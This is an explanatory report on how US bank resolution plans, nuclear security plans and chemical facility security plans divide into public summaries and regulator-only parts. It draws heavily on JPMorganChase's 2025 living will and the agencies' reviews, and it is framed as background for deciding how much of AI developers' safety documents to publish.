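# Public summaries and protected safety plans: what bank, nuclear and chemical regulation show for AI developers

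## Why would a regulator split a safety plan into a public part and a protected part?

In the United States, several regulators require firms whose failure could hurt many people to write a plan for disaster. Large banks plan for their own bankruptcy, nuclear plants plan their defence against armed attackers, and until 2023 high-risk chemical facilities filed security plans against terrorism. Officials read the whole plan, while everyone else gets a summary, some overall results, or nothing. Developers of the most capable AI models, and the lawmakers who have begun to regulate them, now face a similar choice about how much of the developers' safety documents to make public.

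The split is easiest to see in banking, because each bank writes one plan in two parts. This resolution plan, or living will, sets out how the bank could go through bankruptcy without a government rescue or wider damage. Anyone can download the public part of JPMorganChase's July 2025 plan, which is more than a hundred pages long (JPMorganChase, 2025). The bank explains that only its parent company would enter bankruptcy, while the subsidiaries that take deposits and process payments would keep operating with money set aside for them. It reports that at the end of 2024 it had about $834 billion in cash and easily sold assets, and $547 billion in capital and long-term debt that could absorb losses. It also says that it has identified 21 businesses it could sell in a crisis, studied the potential buyers of each, and prepared a playbook for each sale.

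The protected version goes to the Federal Reserve and to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. Under the current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2019), a full plan must show what money each important subsidiary would need and where it would come from, how long each step would take, and which obstacles could stop it. The bank must also name its major trading partners and analyse whether the failure of any one of them could bring it down. (The largest banks file every two years and alternate between a full plan and a shorter one; 2025 was a year for the shorter one, which still covers capital and liquidity.)

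In its public filing, JPMorganChase reports that the two regulators told it in June 2024 that its forecasts could not take in changed market conditions quickly enough, particularly when it modelled the unwinding of its derivatives. The bank says it has since improved the forecasts and believes it has dealt with the criticism, but only the regulators can check whether it has.

### Three regimes

Unlike in banking, the public gets no summary of an individual nuclear or chemical security plan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) protects a category of unclassified material called Safeguards Information, a term unrelated to "safeguards" on AI models. The category includes a plant's detailed security measures and the location of its vital equipment, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safeguards Information Program* (2024). For chemical sites, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure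 Security Agency (CISA) ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). Plans under that programme had their own protected category, which CISA describes in *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)*.

| | Large banks | Nuclear plants | Chemical facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Dodd-Frank Act, section 165(d) | Atomic Energy Act, section 147, for the secrecy of security details | CFATS regulations, 6 CFR Part 27 |
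| Who writes the plan | The bank; its board approves it | The plant's operator | The facility |
| Who reads all of it | Federal Reserve and FDIC; a council of financial regulators on request | NRC, and people with a need to know | CISA, and authorised users with a need to know |
| What the public gets | A public version of each plan | Aggregate results of security inspections | Nothing from the security plan; parts of separate accident-prevention plans |
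| In force? | Yes | Yes | No; authority lapsed on July 28, 2023 |

The accident-prevention plans in the last column fall under the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program, which covers leaks and explosions and is separate from the security rules.

### Reasons to withhold

Nuclear plants keep details such as guard rotas secret almost entirely because these details would help an attacker and are useful to almost nobody else. This is also the main reason for secrecy at chemical sites. The firm's commercial interests hardly matter, because the people at risk from a leak would be those who live nearby. Some facts are harder to classify because both attackers and the public have a use for them. The amount of chlorine in a tank matters to a saboteur choosing a target, and just as much to a family deciding whether to live down the road.

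Of the reasons for secrecy, banks raised competition most openly. When the Federal Reserve and the FDIC drafted the living-will rule in 2011, they received 22 comment letters, and confidentiality came up often. The agencies' *Resolution Plans Required* (2011) summarises the argument that the plans would hold sensitive business information whose release would significantly harm the firms' ability to compete. For example, a buyer who knew what price JPMorganChase expected in a crisis for one of its 21 saleable businesses would have little reason to offer more. But the firm claiming this harm is also the one that would suffer it, so this reason most needs a check by somebody else.

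Publishing a safety plan can cause harm even if no attacker or rival uses it. Banks make loans that last for years with money that depositors can withdraw tomorrow. If a bank published the exact level of cash at which it would prepare for bankruptcy, depositors would have reason to withdraw their money before others did as its cash fell towards that level. Their withdrawals would reduce its cash further and could cause a sound bank to fail. JPMorganChase sets such trigger levels, and after the bank failures of 2023 it raised the outflows it assumes in its stress tests.

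The closest the regulators came to citing the risk of a run in their 2011 case for confidentiality was to write that release could hamper their efforts to wind banks down in an orderly way in a crisis. *Resolution Plans* (2016), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, accepted that some sensitive information needs safeguarding "to protect companies and markets". The argument that disclosure could cause a run is much stronger for trigger levels than for verdicts on a plan. In April 2016 the regulators announced that at least one of the two agencies had judged the plans of seven of the eight largest US banks not credible. No run followed, though these banks were in reasonable health at the time and a weak bank might have fared worse.

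The remaining reason is to encourage candour. A bank must identify the weaknesses of its plan in the full living will, and it would probably describe them more vaguely if it expected them to be published. In 2011 the regulators argued that release would reduce the quality and extent of what firms told them. This is hard to test, because nobody can compare the plans that banks wrote in confidence with the ones they would have written for the public. Candour also matters less where a regulator can find things out for itself. The bank rule already requires each firm to provide any further information, and access to any staff, that the two agencies jointly consider necessary for the review.

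For banks, then, the written justification for confidentiality rests mostly on competition and candour, and less on the fear of a run. The industry also pushed for confidentiality, and The Clearing House (2011), an association of large banks, listed it among the changes it had advocated that appeared in the final rule. Most commenters wanted the plans fully exempt from public-records law. The regulators agreed that large portions would be exempt, but they recognised that the plans would also contain much that was harmless or already public, and they required each bank to divide its plan in two so that this material could be released.

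### Reasons to publish

In August 2025, the Federal Reserve released the latest public versions of the plans for eight domestic and 56 foreign banking groups, and gave transparency as the purpose (Federal Reserve, 2025). That term covers several benefits.

Publishing part of a plan lets outsiders catch mistakes and gaps. *What Can We Learn from Publicly Available Data in Banks' Living Wills?* (Bright, Glasserman and colleagues, 2016), a study from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, compared the public versions of the eight largest US banks' living wills with other public data. Citigroup operated in 100 jurisdictions but mentioned only two foreign supervisors. The banks' lists of critical operations also looked short for firms of such breadth, and the researchers suspected an undercount.

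Investors and customers can also judge the firm, and in principle charge a badly prepared bank more for its funding. The early evidence for this is weak. GAO interviewed nine academics and credit rating agencies about the public versions of 2012 to 2014, and nearly all found them uninformative. Most of the banks GAO interviewed had heard little or nothing from shareholders or creditors about their plans. After regulators demanded more detail for 2015, most of the people GAO asked again saw an improvement but still wanted more. Bright and colleagues concluded that a reader could not tell from the 2015 versions whether a bank would get through bankruptcy without extraordinary government support. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the summary contains enough detail for a lender to tell a good plan from a bad one.

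Publication also lets people judge the regulator. GAO's main complaint was that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had not disclosed how they decided whether a bank's plan was credible, or why they excused many smaller firms from most of the requirements. GAO argued that without this information, outsiders could not know whether the agencies treated firms consistently. Two academics told GAO that, after the failures of 2008, regulators were asking the public for too much trust. The agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to disclose more. They could do so without publishing any part of a bank's plan, and none of the reasons for secrecy weighs strongly against this kind of disclosure.

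Finally, the public part of a plan can help people protect themselves. Anyone who buys bonds from JPMorganChase's parent company can learn from the public filing that, if the plan works as designed, the parent's shareholders and creditors would bear all the losses. A neighbour of a chemical plant needs to know what could leak and how far it would travel. This benefit requires more specific disclosure than the others, because the neighbour needs facts about that particular plant, not aggregate figures.

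### Who may read, and who may ask

A person may see the protected part only if a specific task requires it, a rule known as "need to know." Rank or a clean record is not enough. CISA, for example, required both a need to know and an Authorized User number, which people obtained through training and an application. An engineer with a number and a job at one plant would still not be entitled to read another plant's security plan. The NRC handles requests from people outside its licensing process case by case.

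Limits of this kind make leaks less likely, but they also stop people from learning from each other. GAO found a similar effect in banking, although banks do not use the phrase "need to know". Regulators treated their feedback on each plan as confidential, and firms could not discuss it among themselves. A bankruptcy lawyer told GAO that everyone would gain if banks could work together on shared obstacles.

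The Freedom of Information Act governs what the general public can get. Anyone may ask a federal agency for a record, and the agency must release it unless an exemption applies. Four exemptions matter here:

- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as Safeguards Information.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.
- Exemption 7(F) covers law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety.
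- Exemption 8 covers reports on the examination or condition of banks, made by or for their regulators.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC expected FOIA exemptions 4 and 8 to cover large portions of the living wills. But they did not treat the bank's own label as final. If someone requests a plan, the agencies must decide which passages are exempt and whether they can separate and release the rest.

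### Five questions to ask of any split

Two regimes can both publish a summary and keep a plan confidential, yet differ in almost every other way that matters. Five questions reveal these differences, and the bank rule illustrates how to answer them.

1. Who writes the public version? At a bank, the bank does. It must cover a set list of topics, but beyond that Bright and colleagues found broad discretion, and the 2015 versions ran from 30 pages to 102. The main chapter of JPMorganChase's filing has the title "Resolution Planning and Why JPMorganChase Is Resolvable".

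2. Who decides what is withheld? The bank draws the line between the two parts and can ask for confidential treatment. The agencies rule on the exemptions if a request for the plan comes in.

3. Who reads the whole? The Federal Reserve and the FDIC read the bank plans, and a council of financial regulators can ask for them. Numbers matter here as well as legal access. The Federal Reserve assigned 144 staff to the 2015 plans of eleven of the largest filers, and in the years before that the two agencies had taken about nine months on average to give feedback.

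4. What follows if the plan is bad? The agencies distinguish a shortcoming, which raises questions about whether a plan is feasible, from a deficiency, which could undermine it. A bank with a deficiency normally has 90 days to submit a revised plan. If that fails, the agencies can impose stricter capital or liquidity requirements or limit the bank's growth, and after two more years without a fix they can order it to sell parts of its business. They must act jointly at every step, so one agency alone cannot force the issue.

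5. How can an outsider challenge a redaction, that is, a passage missing from a published document? For bank plans the route is a request under the Freedom of Information Act and, if the agency refuses, a lawsuit. The person asking has to argue for the release of text that he or she has never seen. The bank rule itself gives private parties no right to sue over a plan, or over what the regulators did with it.

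## What does the public see of a bank's living will, and what do the regulators see?

Congress introduced living wills in section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. It left the details to the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which wrote a joint rule. The rule appears in title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as part 243 for the Federal Reserve and part 381 for the FDIC. It sets which banks must file, how often, and which topics every public version must cover.

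### Who files, and how much

The rule covers the eight largest and most complex US banks and any other bank holding company (a company that owns banks) with at least $250 billion in assets. A foreign bank's worldwide assets count towards that threshold, so it may have to file even if its American business is small.

| Who files | How often | What they file |
|---|---|---|
| The eight largest and most complex US banks | Every two years | A full plan and a targeted plan in turn |
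| Banks in the Federal Reserve's categories II and III, the groups of large firms below those eight | Every three years | A full plan and a targeted plan in turn |
| All other filers, chiefly foreign banks with smaller US businesses | Every three years | A reduced plan each time |

In 2025 JPMorganChase filed a targeted plan, the shorter kind of living will. A targeted plan covers capital, liquidity and how the bank would put new capital into its subsidiaries. It must also answer questions that the two agencies set at least 12 months in advance. For 2025, they asked JPMorganChase how it would keep critical operations running if it had less money in bankruptcy than it needed, and what foreign regulators would have to do for its strategy to work.

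In a reduced plan, the bank describes only the important changes since its last plan and any effect they had on its strategy.

Between filings, a bank has 45 days to notify the agencies of a major merger and explain how it affects the plan. The agencies can also demand an update. After buying Discover, for example, Capital One filed an interim update, and the Federal Reserve (2025) released a public summary of it that October, with a full plan to follow by July 1, 2026.

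### The eleven public items

The public version of a full or targeted plan is an executive summary that describes the bank's business and covers eleven items. The bank must cover each item only "to the extent material to an understanding of the covered company". The table lists these items beside the related details that a full plan must give the regulators.

| What the public version must cover | What a full plan must add |
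|---|---|
| 1. Names of the important subsidiaries | Who owns and manages each one, and how its accounts feed into the group's |
| 2. Main business lines | Which subsidiaries each business depends on, and what the bank would do if the business failed |
| 3. Assets, liabilities, capital and main funding sources, for the group or its segments | The money each important subsidiary would need in normal times and in failure, and the money available to it |
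| 4. Derivatives and hedging | How the bank books its trades, and which legal entity holds each important hedge |
| 5. Memberships in important payment, clearing and settlement systems | Which subsidiaries and businesses rely on each system |
| 6. Foreign operations | The location, licences and managers of each important foreign office |
| 7. Main supervisors | Contact details, and the foreign authorities that would handle a foreign subsidiary's failure |
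| 8. Principal officers | The senior official responsible for the plan |
| 9. Governance of resolution planning | How often the board receives reports, and the results of exercises that test the plan |
| 10. Main management information systems | An inventory of the systems, and any gaps in the bank's ability to produce data quickly |
| 11. The strategy "at a high level", including the range of possible buyers | The assumptions, the specific actions, the time each step would take, the known weaknesses and the timetable for fixing them |

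The public list is shorter for a reduced plan and covers only the important subsidiaries, the main business lines, the principal officers and the high-level strategy, including which insolvency laws would apply.

Most of the left-hand column is an inventory. Some of the most revealing parts of the full plan have no public counterpart. The bank doesn't have to tell the public about its major trading partners, for instance, or about the links between its subsidiaries, which it must map for the regulators. These links include shared staff and computer systems, loans and guarantees within the group, and contracts under which a default by one subsidiary counts as a default by another. Through such links, a failure in one part of a bank can bring down a part that was otherwise sound.

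The eleven items also do not require a bank to mention any weakness, though JPMorganChase did report the criticism it received in June 2024.

Under the rule, banks on the three-year cycle may request a waiver from parts of a full plan, but not from anything the public version must contain. The request has a public part that lists the requirements the bank wants to skip and a confidential part, for regulators only, that explains why.

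### How much money the bank would need

For the eight largest banks, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have described in much more detail what they expect in the protected version, in guidance that JPMorganChase dates to 2019. Each subsidiary that is meant to keep operating needs enough capital and cash to survive its parent's bankruptcy. The bank has to estimate both amounts, which supervisors call RCEN (capital) and RLEN (liquidity).

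To estimate how much liquidity each subsidiary must have, the bank forecasts the subsidiary's daily cash flows and finds its peak funding need. It then adds the minimum cash the subsidiary needs for daily operations. The parent should file for bankruptcy before the group's cash and easily sold assets fall below the total for all subsidiaries.

A related test applies before bankruptcy. The bank must model a stress of at least 30 days, work out which subsidiaries would run short, and hold enough liquid assets at the parent to cover all the shortfalls. It may not assume that one subsidiary's surplus can cover another's deficit. Suppose one subsidiary would be $10 billion short, another would be $5 billion short, and a third would have $20 billion to spare. The group as a whole would have $5 billion more than it needs, but the parent must still hold $15 billion because a foreign supervisor, for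 example, might refuse to let the surplus leave the country. A surplus across the group is therefore weak evidence that the plan would work.

The agencies also expect banks to set specific triggers, based on capital, liquidity and market conditions, for informing the board, moving money to subsidiaries and filing for bankruptcy. The triggers must come early enough for lawyers to prepare the bankruptcy petition.

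### What JPMorganChase's 2025 filing leaves out

JPMorganChase reports that it held $834 billion of liquid assets at the end of 2024, and an average of $861 billion over the last three months of the year. It had another $594 billion in securities that it could sell quickly. The $834 billion excludes surplus assets at its main bank that it could not transfer to affiliates outside that bank, which is the problem in the example above. The company says that the $834 billion "would more than cover peak short-term cash outflows in financial stress", but it does not give a figure for the peak beside that claim. It also says that it places some resources with its subsidiaries in advance and holds the rest in a central buffer at an intermediate holding company. What each subsidiary would need appears only in the protected version, so public readers cannot tell whether the resources are enough.

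The public version must also describe the bank's derivatives. JPMorganChase discloses that the agencies criticised its forecasts and asked it to show that it could sort its derivatives by trading partner when modelling the wind-down of its trading business. It says it has responded to both points. Readers learn what worried the regulators, but not how large the forecast losses were or which trading partners' contracts would be hardest to wind down. A creditor trying to price the bank's debt would care most about the size of the losses.

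The bank reports that it has "appropriate triggers, governance and reporting capabilities in place", along with tested playbooks for its managers and directors. It says its recovery plans, which are meant to prevent failure, would start long before bankruptcy. The bank does not give the trigger levels here.

The case for hiding trigger levels is that disclosing them could cause a run. The same risk applies to the estimate of the total liquidity the bank would need in bankruptcy. The agencies expect the parent to file before its liquid assets fall below that amount, so anyone who knew the estimate would know roughly when the bank planned to file. This is a good reason to withhold the current estimate, but a weaker reason to withhold an old one or to give no indication of how far the parent's liquid assets exceed the estimated need.

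### How the agencies review a plan

The bank's board must approve the plan before it goes to the regulators and record the approval in its minutes. A foreign bank's board may delegate this. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC then review the plan together and must send the bank a joint letter within 12 months, unless they decide that exceptional circumstances justify a delay. The bank receives a letter even if the regulators find no fault.

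If only one of the agencies considers a fault serious enough to be a deficiency, the fault counts as a shortcoming at most. But a shortcoming that the bank has not dealt with by its next plan may become a deficiency.

After a notice of deficiencies, the bank must submit a revised plan in which it explains what it has changed, describes any restructuring and its timetable, and argues why the plan is now credible. If the revision is late or inadequate, the agencies may impose stricter requirements or limits on growth, which last until both agencies agree that the bank has fixed the problem.

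Before ordering a bank to sell parts of its business, the agencies must consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators, and find that the sale is necessary for an orderly bankruptcy.

After a bank files its plan, it can take more than three years before the agencies can order a sale. For a plan filed on July 1, 2025, the revised version would be due at the end of September 2026 if the agencies used their full 12 months and the bank its 90 days. Even if the agencies rejected it and imposed restrictions that same day, they could not order a sale until two years later, at the end of September 2028. They can shorten the 90 days, and they can extend any of the deadlines. The sanctions can push a bank to reorganise in good times, but they would be too slow to help once it was in trouble.

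If a bank fails, its plan does not bind the bankruptcy judge, the FDIC or any other authority that takes over part of the bank. The rule also gives private parties no right to sue, so a creditor who relied on the public version cannot use the rule to hold the bank to the plan.

Ordinary contracts can still make parts of the strategy binding. In their guidance, the agencies asked the largest banks to consider an agreement, backed by collateral, that commits the parent to support its subsidiaries when defined triggers are met. The agreement is meant to survive legal challenges from the parent's creditors, who could claim the money if it stayed with the parent.

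### The verdicts on the 2025 plans

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC released the public versions within five weeks of their due dates. Those due on July 1, 2025 came out on August 5, and those due on October 1 came out on October 23. The second batch covered 15 more large banks, five domestic and ten foreign.

The agencies' findings took much longer to come out. On May 22, 2026, the agencies announced that they had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in any of the plans due in July 2025, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026). They published the letters to the October filers on September 29, 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026), two days before the 12-month limit.

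Anyone can read these letters, but some reveal more about a particular bank than others. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists individual letters to 14 firms, including the eight largest US banks, and a single template letter for 53 of the foreign banks that filed by July 2025.

A legal analysis on Mondaq, *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar*, calls the clean result a marked departure because regulators had found shortcomings at some of the eight largest US banks in each earlier round. It also reports that the agencies considered the derivatives problem solved at the four banks where they had found it in 2023. JPMorganChase is probably one of the four, since its shortcoming fits that description. In the public version of its plan, the bank could only assert that it had fixed its forecasts, and the public had to wait almost 11 months to learn that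 the regulators agreed.

The clean result may mean that the plans improved, that the review became less demanding, or both. Outsiders can read only the summaries and the letters, so they have little evidence for deciding between these explanations. When the agencies accepted the derivatives fixes, they cited confirmation by the banks' own risk managers and internal auditors. The Mondaq analysis connects the lighter feedback with the Trump administration's deregulation and with staff shortages at the agencies.

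The eight largest banks must file their next full plans in 2027. For that round, the agencies made only two broad requests of most of them: to keep improving how they test their capabilities and prepare for a shortage of money, and to account for changes in the markets and in their own business. The agencies also expect to run more tests of their own.

### Arguments over the rule in 2026

The text of the joint rule was still unchanged in July 2026. Later that month, the law firm Freshfields wrote in *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026) that the section 165(d) regime was "not being revised at this time". But two members of the FDIC's board want changes.

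Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency and sits on the FDIC board, abstained from the board's vote on the May letters. Gould (2026) called the process "extralegal", arguing that the agencies had used letters and guidance to impose costly obligations, including the RCEN and RLEN estimates, without first inviting public comment. He also wanted more time between plans, and he thought it pointless to try to remove the risk that a failure would depart from the plan, because he believed any failure almost certainly would.

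Gould's legal complaint has some substance. The agencies say their guidance lacks the force of law, but they also say they may find a plan not credible if it does not deal satisfactorily with the topics in the guidance. A bank facing limits on its growth is unlikely to treat such guidance as optional. Gould does not dispute that section 165(d) requires plans of some kind, according to JD Supra's *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*, which summarizes a speech he gave in January.

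His practical objection is a weaker reason to ask banks for less. If nobody can predict how a bank will fail, it makes sense to check that the bank could cope with several kinds of failure, as the "contingency strategies" he criticised are meant to do. Readers of the public versions cannot tell whether these strategies are worth their cost.

The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, was more cautious. In his *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*, he said that he expected to talk to the Federal Reserve about "reconsidering elements" of the process, but he gave no details. Both agencies would have to agree to any change to the joint rule. A longer filing cycle would mean fewer public versions. Banks once filed every year unless the agencies chose another interval, so the public already gets these versions less often than it did.

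### The separate rule for insured banks

The FDIC also has its own rule, which is easy to confuse with the joint one. Under section 165(d), the parent company plans for its own bankruptcy, and both agencies judge the plan. The FDIC's rule applies to the insured bank that holds the deposits. If that bank fails, it does not go through bankruptcy. The FDIC takes it over under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, and the plan helps the FDIC do this. In August 2025 the FDIC released the public versions of 12 of these plans on the same day as the section 165(d) summaries.

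The FDIC first adopted this rule in 2012 and tightened it in June 2024, after Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed in 2023. The FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions* (2024) requires banks with at least $100 billion in assets to file full plans, and banks with $50 billion to $100 billion to file less detailed information.

The FDIC began to relax its requirements soon afterwards. In April 2025 it waived several of them, including a detailed failure scenario from some banks. For July 2026 it asked the insured banks in the eight largest groups for an interim supplement instead of a full submission, according to *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026) in ABA Banking Journal, the American Bankers Association's magazine.

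On June 25, 2026, the FDIC proposed to go much further. Freshfields lists the main changes:

- Insured banks would no longer write a public version.
- Their boards would no longer have to approve what they file.
- The FDIC would stop judging whether a submission is credible, and stop testing whether banks can do what they describe.
- Only banks with at least $100 billion in assets would file, once every three years. The FDIC estimates that 16 of the 48 banks now under the rule would drop out.

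Hill argued for the change by saying that banks had been producing "lengthy narrative plans" when the FDIC needed key information for handling a failure, as ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026) quotes him. His argument is about usefulness and cost, and does not depend on the public versions having harmed anyone. Once a filing consists mostly of data about computer systems, deposit accounts and contracts, there may be little left that a bank could safely or usefully summarise. Even so, the public would lose both the summaries and the assurance that the regulator had judged the hidden part and could reject it.

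Instead of requiring tests, the FDIC proposed a small discount on deposit insurance premiums for large banks that volunteer. A bank's premium rate would fall by half a basis point (0.005 percentage points) if it passed a test of its virtual data room, the online store of records that potential buyers would study if the bank failed. The rate would fall by another half a basis point if the bank gave the FDIC access to certain data.

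Comments on the proposal closed on August 31, 2026. In the meantime, the FDIC has exempted all banks covered by the current rule from filing in October 2026 and throughout 2027. If it adopts the proposal unchanged, JPMorganChase's parent company will still have to publish a summary of its bankruptcy plan, but the subsidiary that holds customers' deposits will publish nothing about its own plan.

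## Did living wills change the banks, and could outsiders tell?

The largest banks first filed living wills in 2012. Since then they have changed how they borrow, how they write contracts and how their subsidiaries share staff and computer systems, and there is fairly good evidence that the plans were one of the reasons. Outsiders learned most of this from regulators and auditors. The banks' published summaries were a poor guide to which banks had workable plans.

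### The verdicts since 2016

In the first three rounds, from 2012 to 2014, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC sent the banks guidance and did not jointly reject any plan, according to GAO. The first joint rejections came on April 13, 2016. The agencies announced their verdicts on the eight largest US banks in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016):

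- Both agencies rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorganChase, State Street and Wells Fargo.
- The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's.
- Neither agency rejected Citigroup's plan, although both found shortcomings in it.

The five banks whose plans both agencies had rejected had to fix the deficiencies by October 1, 2016 or risk penalties. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, whose plans were each rejected by only one agency, had until their next full plans, in July 2017, and faced no immediate threat of penalties.

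The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* lists the seven areas the agencies concentrated on: capital, liquidity, governance, operational capabilities, legal structure, derivatives and trading, and responsiveness. On governance, for instance, they asked whether a bank's triggers would warn its directors early enough to prepare for bankruptcy. On capital, they asked whether the parent could get money to its subsidiaries without the parent's creditors blocking the transfer.

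Wells Fargo had deficiencies in three areas: governance, the services its subsidiaries share, and "legal entity rationalization", which means arranging subsidiaries so that the bank can sell or close one business without disrupting the rest. By October 2016 it had fixed only the governance deficiency. In December the agencies barred it from setting up international bank entities and from buying any non-bank subsidiary (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). They also threatened to freeze the size of its non-bank and broker-dealer assets if its next attempt failed. The other four banks had fixed their deficiencies in time.

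Wells Fargo's next attempt succeeded, and the agencies lifted the limits on April 24, 2017 (Federal Reserve, 2017), a little over four months after imposing them. Since then, they have not jointly found a deficiency at any of the eight banks.

| Plans filed in | Faults found at the eight largest banks |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Deficiencies at five banks; lesser faults at the other three |
| 2017 | Shortcomings at four banks |
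| 2019 | Shortcomings at six banks, in producing reliable data under stress |
| 2021 | A shortcoming at Citigroup, in data quality and management |
| 2023 | Shortcomings at four banks, over derivatives |
| 2025 | None |

None of the four banks faulted in 2017 had to resubmit its plan, according to regreport.info's *Four big banks’ ‘living wills’ (out of eight) still need work* (2017). regreport.info's *Fed, FDIC announce 2019 ‘living will’ results* (2019) reports that the six banks faulted in the following round had a few months to respond, until the end of March 2020.

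The faults the agencies found became narrower over the decade. In 2016 they were asking whether Wells Fargo's subsidiaries could be separated at all, while by 2024 their main complaint was about how four banks modelled the winding-down of their derivatives. This could mean that the banks improved, that they learned what examiners look for, or that the examiners became easier to satisfy.

Citigroup's record is a reason for caution. The agencies found a data shortcoming in its 2021 plan that was still open in June 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024). They could by then have raised it to a deficiency, but did not. In the same review, the FDIC considered Citigroup's derivatives fault serious enough to reject the plan, but the Federal Reserve disagreed, so the fault counted as a shortcoming. Citigroup received no penalty for carrying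 the data shortcoming from one plan to the next, whereas Wells Fargo lost the right to make certain acquisitions within eight months of its first notice.

In May 2026, the agencies said the derivatives problem was solved at all four banks but did not mention Citigroup's older data fault. Banking Dive reports that they wrote that Citigroup had made "material enhancements to its resolution forecasting systems, models and data", but this was about its estimates for winding down derivatives.

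### What the banks changed

Many of the regulators' demands responded to problems in the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose failure in September 2008 intensified the financial crisis. GAO listed what went wrong in that bankruptcy and counted the steps that 11 of the largest and most complex firms reported in their 2015 public filings. The table pairs Lehman's problems with those steps.

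| What went wrong at Lehman | What firms reported by 2015 | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| The filing counted as a default on its derivatives, and more than 900,000 contracts ended | Joined an industry agreement that delays such terminations | At least 8 |
| Managers lost access to staff and computer systems after the sale of its brokerage | Moved shared services into separate units, made plans to keep key staff, or strengthened contracts between subsidiaries | At least 10 |
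| Information lay in 2,700 software applications around the world | Improved their reporting, for example on the collateral each subsidiary holds | At least 10 |
| Thousands of subsidiaries, organised by product, had mixed up their assets | Cut or regrouped subsidiaries, left businesses, or separated their brokerages | At least 9 |

At least six parent companies had also stopped issuing debt due within a year, limited their derivatives trades with outsiders, or stopped their subsidiaries from guaranteeing the parent's debt. Each step makes it easier for the subsidiaries to keep operating if the parent goes bankrupt. A parent with no short-term debt, for example, has fewer creditors who can demand their money back during a panic.

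GAO took these counts from the banks' own statements, and some of the steps were still under way. In April 2016 the regulators, who had read the protected plans, confirmed some of this. The eight largest US banks had all joined the derivatives agreement, many held substantial long-term debt at the parent company, and many had changed their contracts with outside suppliers so that services would continue as long as the bank met its obligations. The regulators wrote only that these changes "may improve resolvability", and on the same day they rejected five of the plans.

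It is harder to say how much of this the living wills caused. The Federal Reserve was also pressing for more long-term debt through a separate rule, proposed in November 2015. Some firms told GAO that the plans had sped up or expanded projects they had already started. Most of the 15 smaller filers GAO interviewed saw little or no benefit, and one called its plan simply another report it had to file.

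Nine of the larger firms reported that preparing a plan between 2012 and 2015 cost from about $500,000 to about $105 million, although the lowest figure covered only outside advisers and the highest included improvements to the firm's systems. One company had spent about $50 million on such improvements and expected that cost to triple within two or three years. These sums suggest that the larger firms were doing more than writing reports, but they are weak evidence of whether the work succeeded.

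The 2016 deficiencies are better evidence that the regime itself changed the banks. The agencies identified specific faults, set a deadline and threatened a penalty. Four banks fixed their faults within six months, and Wells Fargo did so after the agencies penalised it. This does not show that a plan would work. No company that had submitted a plan had gone through bankruptcy when GAO reported, and the favoured strategy, in which only the parent company files for bankruptcy, was legally untested. Some academics thought it might fail if the losses began in a foreign subsidiary.

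The banks were more confident in public than in private, and a reader of the public versions of their plans would have seen only the confident account. In the 2015 public versions, the largest filers generally indicated that their plans would resolve them within a reasonable time, without wider disruption or taxpayers' money. But around half of the people GAO interviewed at larger firms and among outside experts did not expect a firm to be able to use its plan as a playbook. Officials at one of the largest filers told GAO that the planning had been useful but the plan itself probably would not be usable if the firm failed.

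### Four tests of the public versions

Bright and colleagues tried to use the summaries for their stated purpose. They devised four tests of how easily each of the eight largest US banks could go through bankruptcy, but could run only two using the 2014 and 2015 public versions and other public data.

One test was whether the banks became simpler, because a simpler bank is easier to take apart. The number of critical operations that the banks reported did not change between the end of 2013 and the end of 2014, and at four banks the number of important subsidiaries did not change either. The living wills listed at most a few dozen important subsidiaries per bank. A separate Federal Reserve database listed about 13,700 legal entities across the eight banks in October 2015, some of them 20 layers of ownership below the parent. About 63 percent of these entities were in a catch-all category called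 "Domestic Entity Other", which gave no information about what they did.

Bright and colleagues concluded that the banks had not become less complex, although GAO found that at least nine of 11 firms had reported steps towards simpler structures. Both findings can be true, because GAO counted a firm if it had taken any one of several steps, including some that rearrange subsidiaries without reducing their number. The researchers also compared totals only a year apart, and their data ended before some of the work that the banks described in 2015.

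Bright and colleagues also tested how much each bank's important subsidiaries depended on each other. They counted financial links and operational links, such as shared services, and tried to identify those that connected a business meant to survive with one meant for sale or closure. Only four banks gave enough detail for a full count. At Bank of America, 32 of the 71 operational links were of this kind. Morgan Stanley and State Street gave too little information to count their links at all.

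The researchers could not run the cross-border test because five of the eight banks described their foreign supervisors too vaguely for a count. Wells Fargo referred only to "supervisory authorities in their host countries". Goldman Sachs named 14 for its 50 jurisdictions, while Citigroup named two for 100. Better lists would not have helped much, because the important question is whether a foreign regulator would let money leave its country in a crisis, and the rule did not require the public versions to discuss that.

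The researchers also could not test the parent companies' balance sheets, because the public versions did not provide the figures. They wanted to know whether each parent held little besides liquid assets and its stakes in subsidiaries, and had enough capital and liquidity to support those subsidiaries. The strategy of putting only the parent into bankruptcy depends on this.

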